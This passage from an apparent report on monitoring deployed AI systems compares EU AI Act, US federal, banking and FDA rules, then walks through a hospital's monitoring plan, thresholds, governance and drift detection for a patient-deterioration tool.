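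The deployer must stop using the system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If it finds a serious incident, it must tell the provider first and then the authorities.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for the duty to stop using a system. Suppose the hospital finds that the tool's sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 35%. One manager might argue that the tool now endangers patients because nurses have come to rely on it. Another might reply that it still catches 35 patients a week, some of whom the nurses would have noticed too late. The answer depends on what the nurses would do without the tool, which the Act does not require anyone to measure.

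The amendment does make it easier to check for bias. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed only providers to do this. The hospital could use such data to find out whether the tool misses more patients from one ethnic group than another, if other data were not enough. It would have to protect the data and delete them once it had corrected the bias. It could not pass them to anyone else, so the supplier would receive the finding without the patient records. The amendment does not require anyone to carry out these checks.

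### Logs

High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and help providers and deployers monitor it. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider's duty to keep logs appears in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.

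Six months will often be too short. The hospital would need more than a year of logs to compare this winter with the last. A lender may wait two years to see whether a borrower defaults, and if it deleted its logs after six months, it could lose the record of what the system had recommended and why. The phrase about the system's purpose arguably requires both to keep logs longer, although data protection law is a reason to delete them sooner.

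*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. Recording human checks as well is good practice, since the hospital's log might otherwise show that the tool raised a flag at 3 a.m. but not whether a nurse saw it. The argument is less convincing as a reading of the law. Article 12 expressly requires a record of who verified each result for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but its general rule does not, which suggests that legislators did not mean to require it everywhere.

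Deployers may find it difficult to prove that they meet even the basic duty to keep logs. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy, but they often cannot show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a practitioner's judgement, given without figures. The hospital could test itself in an afternoon by trying to retrieve the log of one flag from five months ago.

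### The postponement

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission had proposed tying the dates to the arrival of technical standards, with a delay of up to 16 months. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The amendment's main reasons for waiting are that both the standards that show providers how to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise them were late. Starting on time would therefore have raised costs without an equivalent gain. Some evidence supports this. Only eight national contact points were on the list by March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). In August, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, was still referring firms to a draft of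 the guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) records that European Digital Rights and other civil-rights groups opposed the proposal. One objection is that people refused a loan or a job during the delay go without the Act's protection. Another is that every extra month of delay lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates unless its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions. The exemption has no end date except for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

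The exemption conflicts with the purpose of monitoring, because a tool whose design never changes would stay outside the Act however far conditions drifted. A supplier might delay a useful redesign to keep its exemption.

The case for delay is strongest for requirements a provider must meet before selling a system, since without a standard the provider may not know how much testing is enough. The case is weaker for deployers' duties, because a hospital can keep its logs and tell the supplier about a fault without a European standard. Deployers depend on providers for instructions and logging software, so the two sets of duties could not have been separated entirely, but legislators could have brought in the deployers' simpler duties first.

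It is also unclear whether Article 72 already applies. Legislators postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 72 is in the ninth. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the provider's monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for Annex I products, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for reporting serious incidents. This may be formally right, but it probably has little effect. The postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that the provider's monitoring is meant to check. Any system on sale today also reached the market before the new dates, so the exemption should cover it. A regulator would therefore find it hard to fine a provider in 2026 for having no monitoring plan.

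### The hospital and its supplier

If the tool were legally high-risk, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Supplier (provider) | Hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Writes the post-market monitoring plan | Follows the supplier's instructions for use |
| Performance | Collects and analyses data from all its customers | Watches the tool on its own wards and informs the supplier |
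| Input data | Tests the tool on suitable data before selling it | Checks the data it controls, such as laboratory results |
| Oversight | Designs the tool so that people can oversee it | Appoints trained staff with authority to act |
| Logs | Builds in logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls |
| Dangerous fault | Corrects, withdraws or recalls the tool | Stops using it and tells the supplier and the authorities |
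| Serious incident | Reports to the authorities | Tells the supplier first, then the authorities |

As a medical device, the tool would come under these rules from 2 August 2028 if the supplier launched or significantly redesigned it after that date. By August 2027 the Commission must also decide where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act. It may limit the logging duties on that basis, but not Article 26 or 72, so the hospital's duty to monitor should remain.

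The hospital could have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and changing the purpose the system was assessed for can count as a substantial modification. If the supplier had designed the tool only for surgical and general wards, a hospital that adapted it for maternity might have to write its own monitoring plan. Under the amendment, the original supplier would have to give the hospital documentation, details of known failures and enough access to test the tool.

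Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The list of finable duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* includes the deployer's duties under Article 26. Article 72 is not on the list, but a provider that failed to monitor could probably still be fined, because the list includes the duty to run a quality management system, which must include post-market monitoring. Each member state decides to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital might face no fine.

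### US federal agencies

In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. A tool that predicts patient deterioration in a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would almost certainly count.

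Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven such practices, including ongoing monitoring with periodic human review. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the practices. They must monitor for harm to a system's performance or security, violations of privacy and civil rights, and changes in the system, its data and the setting in which staff use it. An agency must also have a plan to stop using a poorly performing system until the problem is fixed. If the agency cannot reduce the risk enough, it must stop using the system for good.

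The memorandum comes closer than the EU's rules to requiring an assessment of what a system does for people. According to the National Law Review, an agency assesses a system's impact before and throughout its use, and the assessment covers the expected benefit as well as the model's performance. The veterans' hospital would therefore have to state what the tool was supposed to achieve and revisit that statement later, but it would not have to compare wards with and without the tool.

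M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It kept continuous performance monitoring but merged two categories of risky AI into one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that M-25-21 was still in force in May 2026.

Agencies themselves provide most of the public evidence of their compliance. At least once a year, they publish an inventory of their AI uses, along with any waivers from the minimum practices and the reasons for them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies omit individual entries for common commercial software if they certified by 22 December 2025 that they used it. High-impact uses always needed their own entries.

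An inventory can show that an agency claims to monitor a system, but it is poor evidence of how often anyone checked the system or whether a bad result led to a shutdown. Agencies also decide which uses are high-impact, so they may not apply the required practices to a system they have wrongly left out of that category. An auditor could learn more by choosing twenty high-impact entries at random and asking for the last monitoring result for each.

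### Banks

US banks have had formal guidance on monitoring models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued SR 11-7. It applied to all kinds of statistical models, long before most banks called any of them AI. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

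The new guidance still distinguishes between ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. In ongoing monitoring, a bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's products, customers or markets change. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose a model predicted that 4% of last year's borrowers would default and 7% did. If the gap exceeds the bank's own threshold, the bank considers whether to adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one. In the meantime, it may use an overlay, a correction that staff apply to the model's output.

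The guidance for banks also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. The last condition is easy to neglect. A junior analyst at the hospital may notice that the tool is failing but be unable to persuade the executive who bought it.

Banks have less freedom than EU deployers when they buy a model. Even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret, regulators consider it sound practice for the bank to monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. A hospital that followed the same principle would calculate an AI tool's sensitivity on its own patients, even if the supplier's instructions did not require it.

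In other ways the revision loosened the guidance. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. The old passage on ongoing monitoring called for banks to analyse overrides, because staff who keep rejecting a model's output may have noticed a problem with it. The new passage does not mention overrides. Regulators also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They attribute the changes to supervisory experience and industry comments, but give no figures on how often monitoring had caught a failing model.

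The guidance has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a bank's credit model but not its chatbot. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to ask for information about such systems. Second, the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing a good borrower loses the bank only a little interest, even if the borrower loses a house as a result. Fair-lending law covers discrimination separately, but a bank could monitor its model as the guidance recommends and never find out how its refusals affected applicants.

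An EU bank that uses a high-risk AI system meets its monitoring duty under the AI Act by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Traditionally, a device's maker had to submit any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness to the FDA before making it. This requirement is less practical for a model that its maker wants to retrain every year than for a device like a hip implant.

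In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes to medical devices in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

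For the hospital's tool, the supplier might propose to retrain the model each year on recent records, using the same inputs for the same purpose. It could promise to release a new version to hospitals under the plan only if sensitivity was at least 60% and precision at least 30% on a set of patients the model had never seen, and if sensitivity fell by no more than five percentage points for any group. Extending the tool to maternity would probably need a new application, because it would change the intended use.

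Of the rules covered here, these plans come closest to setting thresholds. The maker proposes the thresholds, the FDA reviews them, and the maker is then bound by them. However, the plans are optional, and the thresholds determine only whether an update may be released. They do not require the maker to withdraw a version already in use if its performance drops at a particular hospital.

Other FDA rules do apply to devices in use. Makers must investigate complaints, and both makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Reporting works better for a broken pump than for a missed prediction, because when a tool fails to flag a patient who then dies, staff may attribute the death to the illness and report nothing. No general rule requires a maker to measure its tool's sensitivity in each hospital.

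On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. The request followed a November 2024 meeting of its digital health advisers, according to the FDA's announcement. *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by the law firm Covington, reports that the agency wanted ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time, and regarded systematic monitoring as increasingly relevant. In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists topics including which measures to use, where the data should come from, how people interact with the devices, and what should trigger a response.

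Comments closed on 1 December 2025. A request for comment is not binding, so it gave makers no new duties. But it shows that a regulator with decades of experience with medical devices was still asking some of the same basic questions as the practitioners at NIST's workshops.

### The rules compared

The duties that start latest carry the largest fines. The US rules for agencies and banks already apply, but an agency that neglects monitoring faces no fine, and a bank faces consequences only if the neglect leads to a more serious problem.

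| Rule | Who must monitor | What they monitor | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and continued compliance | In practice, December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) | Probably up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Operation, following the provider's instructions | December 2027 or August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
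| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Performance and harmful effects of high-impact AI | April 2026 | No fine; the agency must stop using a system that does not comply |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Performance and outcomes, including for bought models | April 2026; similar guidance since 2011 | None for departing from the guidance; action for unsafe practices or breaches of law |
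| FDA device rules | Device makers; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Complaints and harm; updates under an authorised plan | Already in force | Warnings, recalls, court action and fines |

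## Writing the monitoring plan

Most standards and laws leave the organisation to decide what to measure, what thresholds to set and how often to check. It has to settle these in its monitoring plan, and should do so before the system goes live. Once a hospital has paid for a tool and staff are used to it, for example, managers will find it easy to dismiss a month of poor results.

### Purpose and foreseeable harms

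The plan should open by stating the system's purpose specifically enough that someone could later conclude the system had failed. "Improve patient safety" is too vague. The hospital could write that the tool should bring a nurse or doctor to deteriorating adults on surgical and general wards sooner than ordinary rounds would. This wording makes ordinary rounds the comparison and excludes maternity from the plan.

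The plan then lists the harms that staff can foresee. The tool may miss patients whom nurses have stopped looking out for, or work less well for some groups than for others. False alarms take nurses away from other work, and the scores may stop arriving without anyone noticing. Each harm needs either a measurement or a written reason for having none. NIST also suggests recording the metrics that staff considered and rejected, which helps new managers understand earlier choices, such as why nobody tracks accuracy.

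### Choosing a few measurements

A busy committee will probably read no more than two or three measurements for each question (whether the system has changed, whether it is right and what effect it has). In *IMPACC Monitoring*, the University of California, San Francisco describes how it chose measures for its AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Staff reviewed published studies for measures that others had tried, then used a quick consensus process to agree on a first set that was feasible or addressed immediate priorities such as safety, equity and workflow. Starting with what is feasible can favour whatever a computer already counts, so it is safer to choose the important measures first and then look for practical ways to take them.

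The hospital could track change by counting flags and missing blood results. It needs sensitivity and precision to assess correctness. It could assess the tool's effect by timing how long staff take to reach a flagged patient and comparing wards that have the tool with wards that don't have it yet.

The hospital must also choose between overall and subgroup measures. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate each week, five of whom speak little English, and the tool catches two of those five instead of three. Overall sensitivity falls by one percentage point, which is too little to notice. But five cases a week are too few to judge the group separately. The 65 cases in a quarter give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a large gap. The hospital should choose a few groups where it has reason to expect a difference, because if it checks twenty,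 one may well look bad by chance. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI that coordinates patients' care, compares results by language, insurance and site.

### Recording a baseline

A silent trial gives a better baseline than the supplier's published figure, which is easier to get but describes other hospitals' patients. *ClinGuard* sets its baseline this way and recalibrates it whenever the model, the care pathway or the set of policies changes. In eight weeks, the hospital would record about 800 deteriorations, enough to estimate sensitivity with a margin of error of three or four percentage points, compared with ten after one week.

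Measured sensitivity falls when nurses prevent deteriorations, so the hospital needs a second baseline from its first eight weeks of live use and should compare later results with that one. The figures from the silent period remain a useful record of how well the tool predicted before it influenced care.

### Setting thresholds

Each threshold should have an action attached, and two levels work better than one. Suppose the live baseline for sensitivity is 60%. The hospital could investigate if sensitivity over four weeks falls below 55%, which would happen by chance about once every four years. If true sensitivity had dropped to 50%, this check would detect the drop about 97% of the time.

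A lower threshold of 45% in any single week would catch a sudden, large fall. It would trigger a false alarm about once in a thousand weeks and would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 40% in the first week. These calculations assume that patients are independent of one another, so false alarms will be somewhat more common in practice.

Thresholds copied from elsewhere can be useless. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives the example of an alert that triggers when accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%. If the hospital's tool stopped flagging any patients who speak little English, its accuracy for them would be about 95%, compared with 91% for everyone else. This difference would not trigger the alert, and the tool would appear to work better for the patients it neglected.

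### How often to check

The interval between checks should depend on how much harm an unnoticed failure does each week. If sensitivity dropped from 60% to 40%, the tool would miss 20 more deteriorating patients a week. Suppose late treatment seriously harms one in ten of them, or two a week. With checks every four weeks, a failure would last two weeks on average before the next check and seriously harm four patients. With weekly checks, it would harm one. Both figures would be higher if outcome data arrived late or staff responded slowly.

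A simple formula balances this harm against the cost of checking. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *f* the number of failures per week, *h* the harm per week of undetected failure and *T* the number of weeks between checks. Checking costs *c*/*T* a week, and undetected failures cost *fhT*/2. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/*fh*).

If a check costs €200, the tool fails once a year and each week of failure does €20,000 of harm, the best interval between checks is about one week. For a billing tool with the same check cost and failure rate, but only €200 of harm per week of failure, the best interval is about ten weeks. Quadrupling the harm halves the interval. The formula assumes that every check finds the failure. Putting a price on injured patients is uncomfortable, but a hospital that checks every four weeks has implicitly accepted four harmed patients per failure.

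The formula also helps in choosing between continuous and periodic checks. A computer should confirm every five minutes that scores are arriving, because the check takes almost no resources. But reading the records of all 40 patients the tool misses each week would take a clinician ten hours at 15 minutes each, while a random sample of ten would take two and a half. Frequent checks are also less useful when outcomes are slow. A lender that waits two years for defaults gains little from calculating the default rate weekly and would do better to watch for missed first payments.

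Automated checks can show that a metric has changed, but people usually have to work out why. In a hospital example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assigns senior clinicians and safety teams to distinguish real faults from random variation. They meet weekly or monthly, and also after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update. The extra meetings make sense because failures are more likely just after a change.

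### Who looks, who decides and who can switch it off

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations give each model three owners: a clinician who knows the care, a data scientist who can interpret the results and an IT specialist who runs the infrastructure. This division is sensible for reviewing results, but decisions need one named person responsible for them, with a deputy. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a matrix for recording each person's responsibility at every stage of a system's life. They tried their wider method on two systems and interviewed six experts, so the evidence for it is still limited.

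The executive who bought the tool should not decide whether to suspend it. The nurse in charge at 3 a.m. should be able to stop using it on one ward without asking anyone, because if the stop proves needless, staff will only have done ordinary rounds for a night. Restarting it can wait until someone senior can approve it.

The provider and the deployer should each do the monitoring they are better placed to do. A provider with a hundred customers may spot a fault that any one hospital would meet only once in several years. The hospital knows what happened to its patients and doesn't profit from selling the system, so it should calculate sensitivity itself and leave the provider to pool results and watch for software faults. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends settling this division in procurement and governance arrangements, when the hospital still has some bargaining power.

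### What to log, and for how long

For each score, the hospital should log the time, the tool's version, the inputs, whether a flag appeared, who responded and when, any reason given for an override, and the outcome. Detailed logs let an investigator reconstruct a case, but they create another store of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse.

To protect privacy, the hospital can log the few input values under a code and keep the key that links codes to patients somewhere else. This is better than logging only a pointer to the patient's record, because laboratories correct results afterwards and the record may no longer match what the tool received. Keeping the individual entries for eighteen months is enough to compare two winters. After that, the hospital can delete them and keep weekly totals, unless the law or an open investigation requires keeping them longer.

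### Stanford's programme

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, makes most of these decisions in a written plan for each AI system. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three categories. "System integrity" covers uptime, errors and unintended effects of changes to other software. "Performance" covers whether output stays accurate as medical practice changes, and "impact" covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. Each plan specifies the metrics, when to review them, who must act and how. The results inform decisions to update, modify or retire a system.

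Stanford writes these plans before launch. In May 2025 it introduced a model for detecting undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) reports that the workflow came with a monitoring plan covering all three categories.

Data scientists and clinicians share the work of monitoring. *Trust but verify* (Keyes, 2025), a conference talk, explains how Stanford monitors the language models behind ChatEHR, which more than 4,000 clinicians have used to ask questions about patients' records. One kind of tool built on ChatEHR recommends patients for specialist appointments, and clinicians record whether they agree with each recommendation. If disagreement rises, data scientists look for the cause. Because outside companies update and withdraw the language models, Stanford also keeps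 sets of cases labelled by clinicians and tests new models on them. One monthly report showed that GPT-4o mini, an older model, produced claims unsupported by patients' records far more often than two other models, and the team recommended dropping it.

*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed published results. The tool identifies surgical patients who should also be under the care of a hospitalist, a doctor who specialises in treating hospital patients. To set a baseline, three reviewers agreed on the right answer for 232 past cases. The tool flagged 91% of the patients who needed a hospitalist (its sensitivity) and left unflagged at least 95% of those who did not (its specificity).

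From September 2025 to February 2026 the tool assessed 6,193 cases, and doctors recorded their own decision on 1,077 of them. Measured against those decisions, sensitivity was 94%, specificity 74% and precision 58%. Reviewing the disagreements was more useful than the totals. Of the 203 flags that doctors rejected, 52 concerned patients who were bound for intensive care or under surgical services that the hospitalists did not cover, and nobody had written those exclusions into the tool. Of the 19 patients it apparently missed, seven revealed gaps in the written criteria and only two were cases where the model had misread the notes, so better criteria would help more than a better model.

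The drop in specificity is hard to interpret because the baseline used the reviewers' consensus as the standard, while the live figures used individual doctors' decisions. In the 232 past cases, the doctors on duty had identified only 55% of the patients the reviewers considered eligible. Wang and colleagues also examined 15 rejected flags where no hospitalist later became involved and found that six of the patients clearly qualified.

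Doctors gave feedback on 31% of flagged cases but only 13% of unflagged ones, which makes missed patients look rarer than they were. If the cases with feedback were typical of their group, flagged or unflagged, weighting them to match all 6,193 cases gives a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 87%. A plan can avoid this problem by asking doctors to judge a random sample that includes unflagged patients.

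Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events in the first six months. They leave the tool's effects on complications, length of stay and cost to future research, so these results provide little evidence about Stanford's third category.

### How many organisations check

The best figures on practice come from US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey in which 71% of hospitals said they used predictive AI. The hospitals that used it reported the following checks in 2024.

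| Check | At least a few models | All or most models | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

About half of hospitals responded to the survey, and nobody verified their answers. The last column shows that about a fifth of respondents did not know whether anyone checked the models for bias, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually its chief information officer.

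Press coverage of an earlier study suggests that fewer hospitals check their models. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, among users of predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models are almost the same, at 63% and 44%. Including hospitals that checked only a few raises the figures to 80% and 73%. The two accounts probably differ mainly in their definition of checking.

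The usual explanation for not checking is a lack of money and staff. Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals were more likely to check locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. The last of these suggests that expertise matters too. According to IHI, most health systems have neither the staff nor the funding for comprehensive monitoring. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Even Stanford has no general solution to the cost of expert review, though Keyes said it manages by building feedback into tools its clinicians already use.

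Hospitals were less likely to check models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than models that predict risks for inpatients, and the Minnesota researchers suggest that administrative uses wrongly seem safer to some hospitals. Hospitals also cannot count on suppliers for a monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

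### How plans fail

Many hospitals have no baseline of their own for a tool's performance. In an interview for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a physician at a large health system described putting a tool into use and later checking whether its performance matched the published figures. If a supplier had published a sensitivity of 75% and a hospital without a baseline measured 60% a year after launch, the hospital could not tell whether the tool had got worse or had never worked well on its wards.

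A threshold is of little use unless someone is responsible for acting when it is crossed. Three quarters of the hospitals in Chang and colleagues' survey held more than one group accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter held four groups accountable. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each can assume that another will act. Whoever is responsible also needs time to do the work. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as recurring work and warns that managers who treat it as general IT overhead may not see whether their staff have the capacity for it.

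Some monitoring plans measure only what is easy, such as the operational data that deployed systems produce as a by-product. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when such data can support a judgement about the system. A log can show that a nurse opened 95% of flags, but not whether she examined the patients or whether the flags were right. The figure could stay at 95% even if the system's sensitivity halved.

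Finally, a plan may depend on data that the supplier does not share. If the hospital receives flags but no scores, it cannot work out whether a different cut-off would catch more patients. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the baseline is out of date and nobody at the hospital knows. The contract should therefore give the hospital the scores, the version number and advance notice of every change. If the supplier refuses, there are partial substitutes. For example, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, has proposed a separate monitoring model for tools that detect bleeding in brain scans. This model estimates how uncertain each prediction is and warns the clinician when confidence is low.

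### A plan for the hospital's tool

The thresholds in this plan are based on assumed live baselines of 60% sensitivity and 30% precision. The hospital would recalculate the thresholds if its first eight weeks of live use gave different figures.

| Item | What the hospital does | When | Threshold | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Uses the tool to reach deteriorating adults on surgical and general wards sooner | Yearly review | Any proposed new use | Medical director approves or refuses it |
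| Service | Computer confirms that scores are arriving | Every 5 minutes | No scores for 30 minutes | IT specialist on call restores them; nurses in charge rely on ordinary rounds |
| Change | Analyst counts flags (baseline: 200 a week) and missing blood results | Weekly | Fewer than 150 or more than 250 flags, or twice the usual missing results | Analyst finds the cause within two working days |
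| Sudden failure | Analyst calculates sensitivity | Weekly | Below 45% | Clinical lead decides the same day whether to suspend the tool |
| Gradual decline | Analyst calculates sensitivity and precision; clinician reads ten missed cases a week | Every four weeks | Sensitivity below 55% or precision below 25% | Clinical lead investigates with the supplier |
| Fairness | Analyst calculates sensitivity for patients who speak little English | Quarterly | Below 45% | Medical director orders extra checks on these patients and a correction |
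| Response | Analyst times how long staff take to reach flagged patients | Every four weeks | Median above 30 minutes | Senior nurse asks the wards why |
| Benefit | Analyst compares wards with the tool and wards still waiting for it | During the staged launch | No earlier treatment | Medical director decides whether to keep the tool |
| Updates | Analyst tests each new version on stored cases | Before each update | Sensitivity more than three points lower | Clinical lead delays the update |
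| Not measured | Senior nurse observes ward rounds, because no good measure shows whether staff neglect unflagged patients | Twice a month | Any sign of neglect | Senior nurse retrains staff |
| Logs | System records inputs, score, version, flag, response and outcome | Kept for 18 months, then weekly totals only | Staff cannot retrieve a test case | Records manager repairs the log |
| Switching off | Staff return to ordinary rounds | At any time | Staff think the tool may be endangering patients | Nurse in charge stops it on one ward, clinical lead everywhere |

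## Detecting changes in inputs and outputs

The hospital's analyst counts flags and missing blood results every week to detect change. Statistical tests can find changes that these counts miss, but they also raise alarms over harmless changes.

### Plain faults

Many changes come from laboratories, data connections and software rather than from patients. A laboratory may start to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, which makes every value about 88 times larger. If a broken connection stops new blood results from arriving, the tool may keep using the last known value, and a patient who is getting worse will look stable. The tool's supplier may also install a new version overnight. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* lists new software versions and changes in how data are collected among the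 causes of shift.

Simple rules catch faults like these. For each input, the hospital can record the unit, the plausible range and the usual share of missing values, then automatically compare each day's data with that record. A rule also shows which field failed, whereas a statistical test on all the inputs together may show only that something is different. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests describing the normal inputs when a hospital accepts a model and re-evaluating the model when those inputs change.

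Faults are harder to find when every value remains plausible. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from banking. A credit score treats anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender checks the whole population for marketing, which makes everyone look riskier although their actual risk has not changed. Tests for drift cannot distinguish this from a real change in customers, so someone has to investigate.

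It matters whether a change comes from bad data or a changed population, because a bank can repair only the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes to estimate the model's current performance and how much performance a repair would recover. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two sources of change generally improved both estimates.

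### Kinds of drift

Let *x* stand for a patient's readings and *y* for what truly happens to the patient. The joint distribution of the two, *P*(*x*, *y*), can change in several ways, because

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*) *P*(*x*|*y*),

where *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of an outcome given the readings. Dolin and colleagues use the standard definitions:

- In covariate shift, *P*(*x*) changes and *P*(*y*|*x*) does not. Older patients fill the wards, but a patient with given readings faces the same risk as before.
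- In label shift, *P*(*y*) changes and *P*(*x*|*y*) does not. During an influenza outbreak more patients deteriorate, but they look like the patients who deteriorated before.
- In concept drift, *P*(*y*|*x*) changes, as when doctors adopt a better treatment for sepsis.

The tool calculates its scores from *x*, so as long as the version stays the same, its outputs can change only if its inputs do.

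Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to measure without outcomes. The hospital's tool flags 60% of patients who deteriorate and 7.4% of the others (140 of 1,900). If a share *p* of patients deteriorate, the tool flags 0.6*p* + 0.074(1 − *p*) of all patients. That is 10% when *p* is 5%, and 11.6% when *p* is 8%. Precision rises from 30% to 41% between the two, so nurses get more flags and a larger share of them are correct. An analyst can also work backwards from the flagged share to *p*, using a method called black box shift estimation, which Dolin and colleagues mention. The method assumes that patients who deteriorate still look as they did before, and that the others do too.

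Concept drift cannot be detected from inputs alone. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk of the patients whom the tool flags. The tool still flags 200 a week, but 30 of them deteriorate instead of 60, so precision falls from 30% to 15%. A monitor that uses only *x* computes a function of the readings, so the probability that it raises an alarm depends only on *P*(*x*). Since *P*(*x*) has not changed, the monitor will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would have without the new treatment, however much data it has and whatever function it uses. In practice, the treatment may also alter patients' later readings, which a monitor could detect, but the hospital can't count on that.

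### Comparing scores with the baseline

Banks often use the population stability index while they wait to learn which borrowers default. An analyst divides the baseline scores into bands and compares the share in each band at baseline, *q*, with the current share, *p*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*).

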